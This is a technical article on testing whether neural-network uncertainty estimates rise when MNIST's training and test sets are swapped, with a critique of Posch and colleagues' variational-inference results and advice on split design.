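# Swapping training and test sets to check whether a model's uncertainty rises when training data is scarce

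## What the experiment asks, and the concepts it needs

Labelled datasets usually come with a large training set, from which a model learns, and a small test set, which researchers hold back to see how well the model does on new examples. A swap experiment trains the model on the small set and tests it on the large one. A model trained on less data should be less certain of its answers, and the experiment checks whether its reported uncertainty rises.

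MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, is the simplest example. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so after the swap the model has a sixth of the usual examples to learn from. It will almost certainly misread a larger share of the digits, which is not a fault in itself. The experiment checks whether the probabilities attached to its answers also become lower. If they do, a user can still tell doubtful cases from safe ones, but if they stay as high as before, the user gets no warning of the extra errors. Posch, Steinbrener and Pilz (2019), in *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, made this swap on MNIST to get an idea of how their models work with limited training data.

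Exact swaps of training and test sets are rare in the literature and have no settled name. Most of the evidence comes from a related design, the subsampling series, in which researchers train the same model on training subsets of several sizes and test every fit on one fixed test set. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, ran such a series on pictures of clothing and on small colour photographs, with training sets ranging from one image per class to 5,000. Both designs address the same question, but only a swap changes the test images as well as the training images, so it matters which design a result comes from.

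The question matters in practice because many real datasets are small. Valdenegro-Toro is concerned with training sets of fewer than 1,000 samples, which academic benchmarks rarely resemble. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) write that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance. If the model reports high uncertainty instead, a person has the chance to step in.

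### Confidence, weights and the predictive distribution

A digit classifier returns a probability for each of the ten digits, and the ten probabilities sum to one. The largest is the model's confidence. If a network gives 0.9 to "4" and spreads the rest over the other digits, its answer is "4" and its confidence is 0.9. A model is overconfident on average if its average confidence over a large test set is higher than its accuracy.

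A single network's confidence is a weak guide to how well the training data support its answer. Posch and colleagues warn that a network can guess at random and still return a high class probability. This is because ordinary training produces only one set of weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Many other sets might have fitted the same data about as well and would give different answers on a new image, but the single network's confidence doesn't take them into account.

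Bayesian methods try to keep track of these alternatives. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data come in, and update it to a posterior, the distribution over the weights given the training data. With $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, Bayes' rule reads

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

Weights that fit the data well gain probability and weights that fit badly lose it. To predict the class $y$ of a new image $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

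$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

The result is the predictive distribution. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so the right-hand side approximates it by averaging the outputs of $M$ versions of the network.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that in the limit of infinite data, the posterior concentrates and the uncertainty about the weights vanishes. The swap is therefore expected to raise uncertainty. Training on 10,000 digits instead of 60,000 should leave a wider posterior, and the versions of the network should disagree more, though how much more is harder to predict.

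### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and watching a thousand more tosses will not help. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the first toss is just as hard to predict, but seeing it reveals the result of every later toss.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more training data should reduce it. The distinction began in risk analysis and reliability engineering and reached machine learning around 2014, according to the short history in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026).

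Both kinds of uncertainty occur with handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the model has trained on. A neat 7 with a bar through its stem is clear to a reader who has seen a few, and a model may be unsure of it only because its training set contained hardly any. Swapping the training and test sets leaves fewer crossed sevens to train on but doesn't change how ambiguous the scrawl is. So the true epistemic uncertainty should rise and the true aleatoric uncertainty should not.

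Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention and not a property of the data alone, since the same variation may count as either, depending on the class of model and the input features. With a recording of the pen's movement, for example, a model might well be able to tell the 4 from the 9. A model also has to learn its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and that estimate can be wrong when data are scarce. *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), an engineering study, varied the number of training samples but did not swap any sets. Its estimated epistemic uncertainty rose as the number of samples fell, as expected, but the aleatoric part could not be estimated reliably when the dataset was too small. The reported aleatoric uncertainty may therefore change in a swap even though the true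 aleatoric uncertainty does not.

### Splitting the uncertainty with entropy

The usual way to put numbers on the two parts rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For $C$ classes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

in bits. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. It is greatest when all classes are equally likely, which comes to 1 bit for two classes and about 3.32 bits for ten digits.

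Suppose now that $M$ versions of a network give the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one image (each $p_m$ is now a whole list of class probabilities), and write $\bar p$ for their average, the predictive distribution. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Epistemic uncertainty $I$, also called mutual information, is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, use the same definitions and divide each quantity by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, so that it ranges from 0 to 1.

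An example with two ensemble members and two classes shows how this works. The percentages below are the probabilities each member assigns to the first and second class.

| Member A | Member B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
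| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first row is the fair coin. Both members assign equal probability to the two outcomes, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The second row is the trick coin. Each member assigns a probability of 1 to a different outcome, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The averaged prediction and the total uncertainty are the same in both rows, so the individual predictions must be saved to tell the two cases apart.

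When the posterior is right, mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about the label would shrink if one learned the true weights (*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025). Paplhám and colleagues add that for a Bayesian model it equals the expected regret under logarithmic loss, which is the extra loss the model should expect compared with the best possible predictor. A smaller training set should increase that extra loss, so mutual information is a natural quantity to measure when swapping the training and test sets.

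However, mutual information can be low even when members disagree. In the third row, the members prefer different classes, but mutual information is close to zero because each member is nearly undecided. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists other objections, including that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for the first of two classes, mutual information is about 0.28 bits, far below the 1 bit produced by two members that are certain of opposite classes. Mutual information also shows no epistemic uncertainty when members agree confidently, as in the fourth row, even if they are all wrong in the same way. It is therefore sensible to record total uncertainty and confidence alongside mutual information.

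### Methods that produce the predictions

The formulas need several predictions per image, which different methods produce in different ways. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, often five, from different random starting weights, and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version also switches them off at test time, so repeated passes over the same image give slightly different answers with a measurable spread.

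Variational inference follows the Bayesian method more closely. It approximates the true posterior by fitting a simple distribution over the weights, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and then draws sets of weights from this approximation.

Evidential deep learning instead trains one network to output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. The outputs represent the evidence for each class, and a small total means high epistemic uncertainty. A single pass yields the whole distribution, so there are no separate members to compare, and the uncertainty is not necessarily on the same scale as an ensemble's. To put them on the same scale, one can sample class probabilities from the distribution and treat each sample as an ensemble member.

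### Why a large benchmark cannot settle the matter

Most comparisons of these methods use plentiful training data. Epistemic uncertainty should then be small on ordinary test inputs, so a method that reports almost none will look correct even if it couldn't report more when data is scarce. MNIST is an extreme case. The experiments in *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) used only 500 of its training images, on the grounds that more would make the models too accurate for uncertainty on ordinary digits to be relevant. A benchmark with a single training size also can't show whether a model's uncertainty depends on the amount of data.

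The best method on a large dataset may not be the best on a small one. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on five regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number rather than a class. They drew 50 random training subsets at each size. On their synthetic data, deep ensembles ranked above Monte Carlo dropout with 30 training examples but below it with 50. The score used for these rankings combines accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty, so the result does not carry over directly to digit classification. Still, it makes extrapolating from tens of thousands of examples to a few hundred hard to defend.

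### Scarcity and distribution shift

Researchers often test uncertainty differently, by showing the model a new kind of input, which is called distribution shift. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced deep ensembles, describes a test in which networks trained on MNIST digits were shown images of letters. The ensemble members disagreed strongly about letters that looked nothing like a digit but agreed about the letter "I", which resembles a 1. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar test with a digit class left out of training, and another with pure white noise.

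Scarcity means fewer examples of the same kind of input. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) isolates it by keeping only 25% of the training and validation images while the test distribution stays fixed. It argues that because aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the data, a change in uncertainty between the full and reduced versions mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to a swap if both parts of the dataset come from the same source, though the caution about aleatoric estimates still applies.

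Fellaji and Pennerath set two separate requirements for epistemic uncertainty. Its average on a test set should fall as the training set grows, and it should be higher on unfamiliar kinds of input than on familiar ones. A method can meet the second requirement without meeting the first. Paplhám and colleagues show why the two differ. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is an input's probability density in the unfamiliar data divided by its density in the familiar data, and this ratio does not depend on the prediction task. For example, a method trained on digits could reliably flag letters as unfamiliar and still give a crossed seven the same confidence after training on 10,000 digits as after training on 60,000.

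## The published exchange on handwritten digits

Konstantin Posch ran the MNIST swap for his master's thesis at the University of Klagenfurt in 2017, and Posch and colleagues described it in a preprint in 2019. Steinbrener, Posch and Pilz (2020) reported the same swap in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Measuring the Uncertainty of Predictions in Deep Neural Networks with Variational Inference*, with a few more plots. The literature on uncertainty seems to contain no other swap of a benchmark's training and test sets.

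Both papers introduce a new form of variational inference, and the swap was only a side test. The network was LeNet, a 1998 design with about 430,000 weights. The network and the task are both small and old by today's standards, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The choice of what to measure matters more to anyone planning a swap now.

### The network and the conventional models

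LeNet has four layers. The first two are convolutional, which means they slide small filters (5 by 5 pixels) across the image and record where each pattern occurs. The first layer has 20 filters and the second has 50. After each of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. The last two layers are fully connected, so every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The third layer has 500 units and the fourth has ten, one per digit. The 500-unit layer has 400,000 of the network's weights.

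Posch and colleagues first trained the network conventionally, with a single value for each weight, three times: without dropout, with a dropout rate of one half on the 500 units, and with the same dropout on the swapped data. They did not try the swap without dropout.

All three runs used batches of 64 images, a momentum of 0.9 (which carries part of each weight update into the next) and a penalty of 0.0005 on large weights. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell with the step number $i$ as $0.01\,(1+0.0001\,i)^{-0.75}$. The authors kept these settings for the swapped run, so the penalty may have been too weak for 10,000 images.

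### A distribution over the weights

The Bayesian version replaces each weight with a bell curve. Training adjusts the centre $m$ of the curve, and the standard deviation is a multiple $\tau$ of the size of $m$:

$$w = m\,(1 + \tau\,\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

All weights in a layer share one $\tau$, and all biases, the constants that the units add to their inputs, share another, so four layers need only eight values of $\tau$. At $\tau = 0$ the layer is ordinary, and at $\tau = 1$ the standard deviation of a weight is as large as the weight. An earlier variational method gave every weight its own standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters and, according to Posch and colleagues, makes training harder.

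Training looks for the distribution $q$ over the weights that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big).$$

The sum is small when weights drawn from $q$ give high probability to the correct labels $y_i$ of the $n$ training images $x_i$. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. The prior is broad, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 for weights and 10 for biases, so the divergence favours wide distributions. With 10,000 images instead of 60,000, the sum has a sixth as many entries, so the prior has more influence and $\tau$ should be larger.

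The training could have weakened this response, because Posch and colleagues had to divide the divergence by 100 to make the networks converge. This has the same effect as counting every training image a hundred times, so 10,000 images carry the weight of a million and the network should report less uncertainty than the formula prescribes. Posch and colleagues call the need for this division somewhat puzzling but say that it does not matter, because they had no real prior knowledge to express and the weights stayed small anyway. That argument applies to the centres of the bell curves, but the divergence also keeps their widths from shrinking.

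The other detail is $n$, the size of the training set, which the software needs to balance the two terms because training works in batches. If someone leaves $n$ at 60,000 when the training set has shrunk to 10,000, nothing in the method would widen the distributions. Neither paper gives the value of $n$ for the swapped run.

The authors started $\tau$ at 0.4 for weights and 0.1 for biases, except in the 500-unit layer, where they expected more uncertainty and used 1 and 0.2. They then trained the same three versions as before: without dropout, with dropout, and with dropout on the swapped data. To classify a test image, they averaged 100 passes, each with newly drawn weights. The networks with dropout also used Monte Carlo dropout in these passes.

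### Errors before and after the swap

The error rates rose sharply with the smaller training set, for both kinds of network.

| Training data | Conventional error | Bayesian error | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 images, no dropout | 0.90% | 0.85% | 5.6% |
| 60,000 images, dropout | 0.75% | 0.71% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 images (swapped), dropout | 1.94% | 1.64% | 15.5% |

These figures come from the preprint. Steinbrener and colleagues give 0.93% instead of 0.90% for the conventional network without dropout, which makes the reduction 8.6% by their figures.

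Posch and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian network is more robust to overfitting and that the result illustrates the advantage of Bayesian deep learning when there are few training images. In their abstract, they claim a 15% lower test error but don't mention that this figure comes from the swapped data.

On the usual split, it is doubtful that the Bayesian network has any advantage. The difference is five images out of 10,000 without dropout and four with it. When the authors ran the Bayesian network without dropout on the test images again, for a separate analysis of uncertainty, it got 94 wrong, up from 85 and slightly more than the conventional network. They attribute the change to the random draws of the weights.

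The gap after the swap is larger, at 0.3 percentage points, but its statistical significance depends on the number of test images. A full swap leaves 60,000 images for testing, which would make the gap 180 images, or about four standard errors, assuming the two networks' errors are independent. However, Steinbrener and colleagues give the size of the test set as 10,000 and make no exception for the swapped networks. If they tested on only 10,000 images, the gap is 30 images, or 1.6 standard errors, and could well be chance. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, and the papers report only one run of each kind.

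Even if the gap is real, its cause is unclear. The Bayesian network used a different form of regularisation from the conventional one, and it averaged 100 predictions with random dropout. Either could have lowered the error even if the weight distributions were poor. The conventional network may also have been too large. Conventional training became as accurate as Bayesian training when the 500-unit layer was cut to 250 units, but the paper reports no swap with the smaller network.

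Part of the rise in error may come from the test images. According to *Cold Case* (2019), a reconstruction of the MNIST test set, the training and test images come from different writers, so a swap also changes whose handwriting the network has to read.

### When a prediction counts as uncertain

Posch and colleagues sort predictions into "quite certain" and "uncertain" by how much the 100 passes vary. For each digit, they drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the 100 probabilities, which leaves a 95% credible interval. A prediction is "quite certain" if the predicted digit's interval doesn't overlap any other digit's interval.

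With only two possible answers, this rule would amount to counting how many passes rank each answer first. The two probabilities sum to one in every pass, so the intervals overlap when the lower end of the top answer's interval is at 0.5 or below. That happens when roughly three or more of the 100 passes rank the other answer first. With ten digits, the rule matches such a count less closely, because two intervals can overlap even if every pass ranks the same digit first.

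The rule therefore responds mostly to disagreement between passes, as mutual information does. If every pass gives a 55% probability to 4 and 45% to 9, the prediction counts as certain even though the two digits have similar probabilities.

On the usual split, the Bayesian network without dropout gave 9,906 correct answers, of which 9,609 were certain and 297 uncertain. Of its 94 errors, 80 were uncertain and 14 certain. The rule therefore marked 85% of the errors and 3% of the correct answers as uncertain. The authors looked at the images for the 14 certain errors and found that more than half resemble the predicted digit at least as much as the true one.

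### Uncertainty after the swap

Neither paper gives these counts for the networks trained on 10,000 images. The published results don't show whether the Bayesian network flagged more images after the swap, or how many of its additional errors it made with certainty. Steinbrener and colleagues wrote that they were still studying how prediction uncertainty depends on the training and test data.

They do add confusion matrices, which count how often each digit was mistaken for each other digit, and ROC curves for the swapped networks. For every possible threshold on a digit's probability, a ROC curve plots the share of that digit's images that pass against the share of other images that pass. After the swap, the Bayesian network's average curve rises much more steeply at the start than the conventional network's, so its probabilities separate the digits better. But the curve depends only on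 the order of the probabilities, so it would stay the same if they all moved towards 0 and 1 without changing order. It therefore can't detect overconfidence.

Posch and colleagues comment only once on uncertainty in the swapped network, and the comment is about its weights. They write that the uncertainties after training are "quite the same" for all three Bayesian networks, but they print the values only for the network with dropout and 60,000 training images. In that network, $\tau$ is 0.76 for the weights of the 500-unit layer and below 0.03 for those of every other layer.

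Taken at face value, this is a bad sign for the method. In simple statistical models the width of the posterior is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a sixth of the data should make it about 2.4 times as wide. A neural network need not follow that rule exactly, but its posterior should still widen somewhat. An unadjusted $n$ in the training objective could explain why it didn't. Some of the values may also have stayed close to their initial values during training. In the second convolutional layer, for example, $\tau$ for the biases began at 0.1 and ended at 0.102. The method can respond to other changes, though. When the authors halved the 500-unit layer, $\tau$ for its weights fell from 0.76 to 0.57.

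The predictions may have become more uncertain even if the weights did not. A network trained on fewer images may separate the digits by smaller margins, so the same relative noise in the weights would change more predictions. Random dropout at test time adds further variation that $\tau$ doesn't include. Checking whether the predictions became more uncertain would require saved predictions from both splits.

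### The follow-up with correlated weights

The method in the swap experiment assumes that all weights vary independently. In *Correlated Parameters to Accurately Measure Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Posch and Pilz (2019) instead gave neighbouring weights in a layer a common correlation, which training adjusts between −0.5 and 0.5. They expected this to make uncertainty estimates more reliable, because different parts of the network could then exchange information.

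They tested the idea on the usual MNIST split, without swapping the training and test sets. They again used LeNet, with 100 or 250 units instead of the 500, and trained for 100,000 steps. The Bayesian networks had no dropout, and they again divided the divergence from the prior by 100. With 100 units, the error was 0.84% for the conventional network and 0.70% for the Bayesian one. With 250 units, the errors were 0.70% and 0.61%, respectively.

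Posch and Pilz used the same overlap rule for certainty, now with 200 draws per image. They also applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The table compares their counts with those for the earlier network with independent weights. Its last row comes from Steinbrener and colleagues, who took GoogLeNet, a larger network already trained on a big photograph collection, and fine-tuned it on 1,952 pictures of fruit and vegetables. Every row uses an ordinary split between training and test sets.

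| Data and network | Correct, certain | Correct, uncertain | Wrong, certain | Wrong, uncertain | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, independent weights, 500 units | 9,609 | 297 | 14 | 80 | 85% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, correlated weights, 100 units | 9,668 | 262 | 14 | 56 | 80% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, correlated weights, 250 units | 9,587 | 352 | 8 | 53 | 87% | 3.5% |
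| CIFAR-10, correlated weights, 95% intervals | 5,894 | 2,074 | 403 | 1,629 | 80% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, correlated weights, 99% intervals | 5,281 | 2,687 | 250 | 1,782 | 88% | 34% |
| Fruit and vegetables, GoogLeNet | 331 | 117 | 1 | 36 | 97% | 26% |

Posch and Pilz call the uncertainty information on MNIST very good. It is useful, since most errors are flagged as uncertain and few correct answers are. But the table gives no clear evidence that correlated weights work better than independent ones. The MNIST percentages are based on 61 to 94 errors per network, which is too few to rank the networks, and the networks also differ in size.

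The two networks with correlated weights also show that weight uncertainty and prediction uncertainty are only loosely connected. In the large layer, $\tau$ for the weights more than doubled, from 0.86 with 100 units to 2.02 with 250, but the number of images flagged as uncertain rose only from 318 to 405. This is another reason not to conclude much about prediction uncertainty from the remark that the weight uncertainties stayed the same after the swap.

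GoogLeNet flagged about a quarter of its correct answers after training on fewer than 2,000 pictures, and the CIFAR-10 network flagged the same share after training on 50,000. A harder task can have the same effect as a small training set, so GoogLeNet's rate alone doesn't establish the response to scarcity that a swap is meant to find. Only an experiment that keeps the task and the network fixed can separate the two causes.

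The share of errors flagged is also a poor summary when the error rate changes, as it does in a swap. With 95% intervals, the rule flagged 80% of the errors both on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST with 100 units, but answers that counted as certain were wrong about once in 700 cases on MNIST and once in 16 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST swap would show a smaller difference. If the rule flagged 85% of the Bayesian network's errors on both splits, the errors it missed would still rise from about 11 to about 25 per 10,000 images as the error rate rose from 0.71% to 1.64%.

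## Choosing the split

A swap is meant to change the number of training examples, but it also changes which examples the model learns from and which it is tested on. If the reported uncertainty rises, any of these three changes could be the cause.

### Comparing the usual split with its reverse

The table shows four ways to train and test a model when a dataset has a large and a small part. The text below refers to each way by its letter.

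| Training data | Test on the other part | Test on a third set |
|---|---|---|
| Large part | A (the usual split) | C |
| Small part | B (the swap) | D |

Suppose a model's average mutual information is 0.02 bits in A and 0.05 bits in B. The model may be less certain in B because it was trained on fewer examples. But the large part may also contain more odd-looking images, which would make any model less certain. If the large part is easier instead, it could hide a real rise in uncertainty.

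The choice of test examples can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, trained classifiers to detect malicious network traffic, using 2,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and repeated this 25 times. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.91 when they chose test examples at random, but 0.75 when they chose test examples unlike the rest, although they drew the training sets in the same way. They did not measure uncertainty, but a model that reports its uncertainty well should also be less certain on such examples.

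The solution is to reserve a third set, train one model on each of the other two, and test both models on the third. This is the comparison of C with D, which use the same test images. Comparing A with C is also useful because both use the same model, so any difference must come from the test images.

A common test set also makes the comparison more precise. *Cold Case* gives an example with 10,000 test images, on which one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. If the errors were on separate test sets of that size, the difference of 30 would be about 1.6 standard errors. On the same images, only those that exactly one classifier gets wrong matter. In the example, the first classifier alone misreads 40 and the second alone misreads 10, so the difference is

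$$\frac{40-10}{\sqrt{40+10}} \approx 4.2$$

standard errors. The same idea works for uncertainty, by taking the difference between the two models' values for each image and averaging.

C and D still differ in which examples the models learned from. To check whether this matters, one can train another model on a random subset of the large part, the same size as the small part, and test it on the third set. If its results match D, the choice of examples makes little difference. If they don't, the subset model is a better comparison for C, since both learned from the large part.

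### How the two parts of MNIST differ

US Census Bureau employees and high school students wrote MNIST's digits. The students' digits are harder to read, and Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, notes that an early evaluation of 46 classifiers found them significantly more difficult. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, explain that they therefore put equal numbers of digits from each group into the training set and the test set, and made sure that nobody's handwriting appears in both.

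The two parts look well matched by this description, but they have different numbers of writers. *Cold Case* traced the images back to their writers, and Wagstaff counts 539 writers in the large part. The approximate figures below combine both sources.

| Group | Large part (60,000 images) | Small part (10,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 250 writers, 116 digits each | 250 writers, 20 digits each |
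| Census employees | 289 writers, 107 digits each | 48 writers, 104 digits each |

After a swap, the model learns from as many students as before but from only a sixth as many Census employees. A random sixth of the large part would instead include nearly all 539 writers, with about 19 digits from each. A swap therefore reduces the variety of handwriting among the employees more than a random subset of the same size would.

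The small part may also be easier to classify. According to *Cold Case*, the images from the 48 employees are very clean and contribute little to the test error. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and *Cold Case* reconstructed the other 50,000. A version of LeNet trained on the large part had an error of 0.82% on the released images and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. Other classifiers also did worse on the reconstructed images, but this isn't independent confirmation, because they were all tested on the same digits.

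If the 60,000 training images are harder by the same factor, a network with 0.75% error on the small part would have about 1% error on the large one with the same training. That would account for about a fifth of the rise to 1.94% in the published swap, if that swap used all 60,000 images for testing. The effect on reported uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

There are three ways to get a third set for MNIST, using the writer labels in QMNIST, the reconstructed dataset.

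| Third set | Images | Includes students? | Are all writers new to both models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recovered test digits | 50,000 | Yes | No |
| Writers who appear in neither part | About 280,000 | No | Yes |
| A fifth of the large part's writers, removed before training | About 12,000 | Yes | Yes |

The recovered digits are convenient, but the students who wrote them also wrote half of the small part. Only a model trained on the small part would have seen their handwriting, which would make scarcity look less harmful than it is. Wagstaff counts 2,505 writers whose digits are in neither part. They should all be Census employees, because MNIST's creators used all 500 students. Their digits are therefore probably easier than MNIST as a whole.

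Removing a fifth of the writers from each group in the large part avoids both problems. It leaves about 48,000 training images and modestly reduces the ratio of the large part's size to the small part's, from 6 to 4.8.

Anyone who wants separate results for students and employees should also use the writer labels rather than the order of the images. LeCun and colleagues' page describes the first 5,000 test images as the cleaner half, but *Cold Case* found that the first 5,001 came from students.

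### What the swap has in its favour

A swap needs no new data or random draw, so anyone who downloads the standard files gets the same split, and results from different groups are easy to compare.

Its other advantage is the size of the test set. If a model has an error rate $e$ on $n$ independent test images, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

At 2% error, 10,000 test images give about 200 errors and a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, which matches a table in 37steps' *error in error*. 60,000 images give about 1,200 errors and a standard error of 0.06 points. The 95% interval for the error rate shrinks from about 1.7–2.3% to about 1.9–2.1%.

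For estimating the error rate alone, this extra precision is often unnecessary. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, recommend at least 10,000 independent characters when the error rate is around 1%, for example 100 characters from each of 100 writers. The larger test set is more useful for studying high-confidence errors. If these are 15% of all errors, the usual test set contains about 30 and the swapped one about 180.

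The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when each person wrote about a hundred digits. Suppose that errors on two digits by the same writer have a correlation of only 0.01. With 111 digits per writer, the variance of the error rate is then $1 + 110 \times 0.01 = 2.1$ times as large, and the standard error on 60,000 images rises from 0.06 to 0.08 points. One can account for this correlation by estimating the standard error from repeated resamples of whole writers instead of single images.

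A large test set also can't make up for having only one training set. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, illustrate this with a straight line through the origin, where the model estimates only the slope. If its 95% interval for the slope contains the true value, the predicted band contains the true line at every test point; otherwise, it contains the line only at the origin. The share of test points covered is therefore either 100% or 0%, however many there are, even if the method for making intervals is perfect. Neural networks are more flexible, but their errors on different images still have common causes, so evaluating their uncertainty estimates requires repeated training.

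Using a third set gives up most of the gain in test size. At a 2% error rate, a model would make about 240 errors on the 12,000 images from removed writers. A sensible compromise is to compare the two models on those images and use the rest of the large part to study the errors of the model trained on the small part.

### When one ratio is not enough

The main limit of a swap is that it compares only two training sizes, in a ratio set by whoever divided the dataset. The ratio is six to one for MNIST and five to one for CIFAR-10. Two sizes are too few to tell whether uncertainty rises steadily as data become scarce or only below some size.

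The smaller training set may not be small enough to make data scarce. The swapped MNIST training set has about 1,000 examples of each digit, and the networks in the published swap still classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly. If uncertainty hardly rises, the method may be unresponsive to scarcity, or there may have been little extra uncertainty to detect.

### Subsampling series with nested subsets

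A subsampling series is better for measuring how uncertainty depends on training set size, and its samples can be as small as the application requires. Wagstaff ran one on MNIST, training a support vector machine on successively larger samples and repeating this ten times. She measured only errors, but the design works equally well for uncertainty.

The subsets should be nested, so that moving to a larger size only adds examples. They can be built by shuffling the examples of each class once and taking the first 10, then the first 100, then the first 1,000. If each size were drawn separately, an unusually helpful small subset could make the next size look worse than it is. An unrepresentative shuffle can still affect every size in a nested series, so the whole series needs to be repeated with new shuffles.

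Taking equal numbers from each class also prevents chance imbalances between classes. A random draw of 100 digits contains ten of each on average, but with a standard deviation of 3, so one digit could easily have five examples and another fifteen. The model might then be unsure of a digit because that digit is rare in the subset rather than because the subset is small. At 10,000 images the imbalance is negligible, since the standard deviation is about 30 around an average of 1,000. If the classes are unequal in the application, the subsets should keep the original proportions.

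Shuffling matters especially for MNIST. According to *Cold Case*, almost every second training image comes from a Census employee, and these images are still in their original order, one writer after another. About 500 of the first 1,000 images therefore come from only about five Census employees.

The series takes more computing time because each size and each shuffle needs its own training run. Others need a published list of the chosen images, or at least the random seed, to reproduce it exactly.

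### Reversing the split of a small table

Many tests of uncertainty use small tables of numbers instead of images. Sluijterman and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which uses ten regression tables, divides each at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and repeats this 20 times. One of the tables, on the strength of concrete, has 1,030 rows, so reversing its split leaves 103 for training and 927 for testing.

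This is a better test of scarcity than the MNIST swap, because a hundred rows is a small training set for most neural networks. The comparison with the usual split is also fairer, because the division is random. The two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, and the differences tend to cancel out over repeated splits. The larger test set also helps more here. For a classification task with a 20% error rate, the standard error would be 4 percentage points with 100 test rows and 1.3 with 900.

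Reversing the split doesn't make training data scarce for every table, though. The largest of the ten has 515,345 rows, so a tenth of it still provides more than 51,000 rows for training.

Sluijterman and colleagues also warn that a good score on a test set can't show whether a method estimates both kinds of uncertainty correctly. A method might underestimate epistemic uncertainty and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty, and the total could still look right. They recommend simulated data, where the true function and the noise are known. Simulation also lets researchers generate new training sets of any size, which is useful for studying scarcity.

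### Reversed cross-validation

Random reversed splits use some rows for training several times and others never. Reversed cross-validation treats all rows equally by training on each one exactly once. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes ordinary cross-validation, which divides the data into $k$ parts, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on all the others, so the test sets never overlap. The reversed form trains on each fold in turn and tests on the other $k-1$, so the training sets don't overlap but the test sets do.

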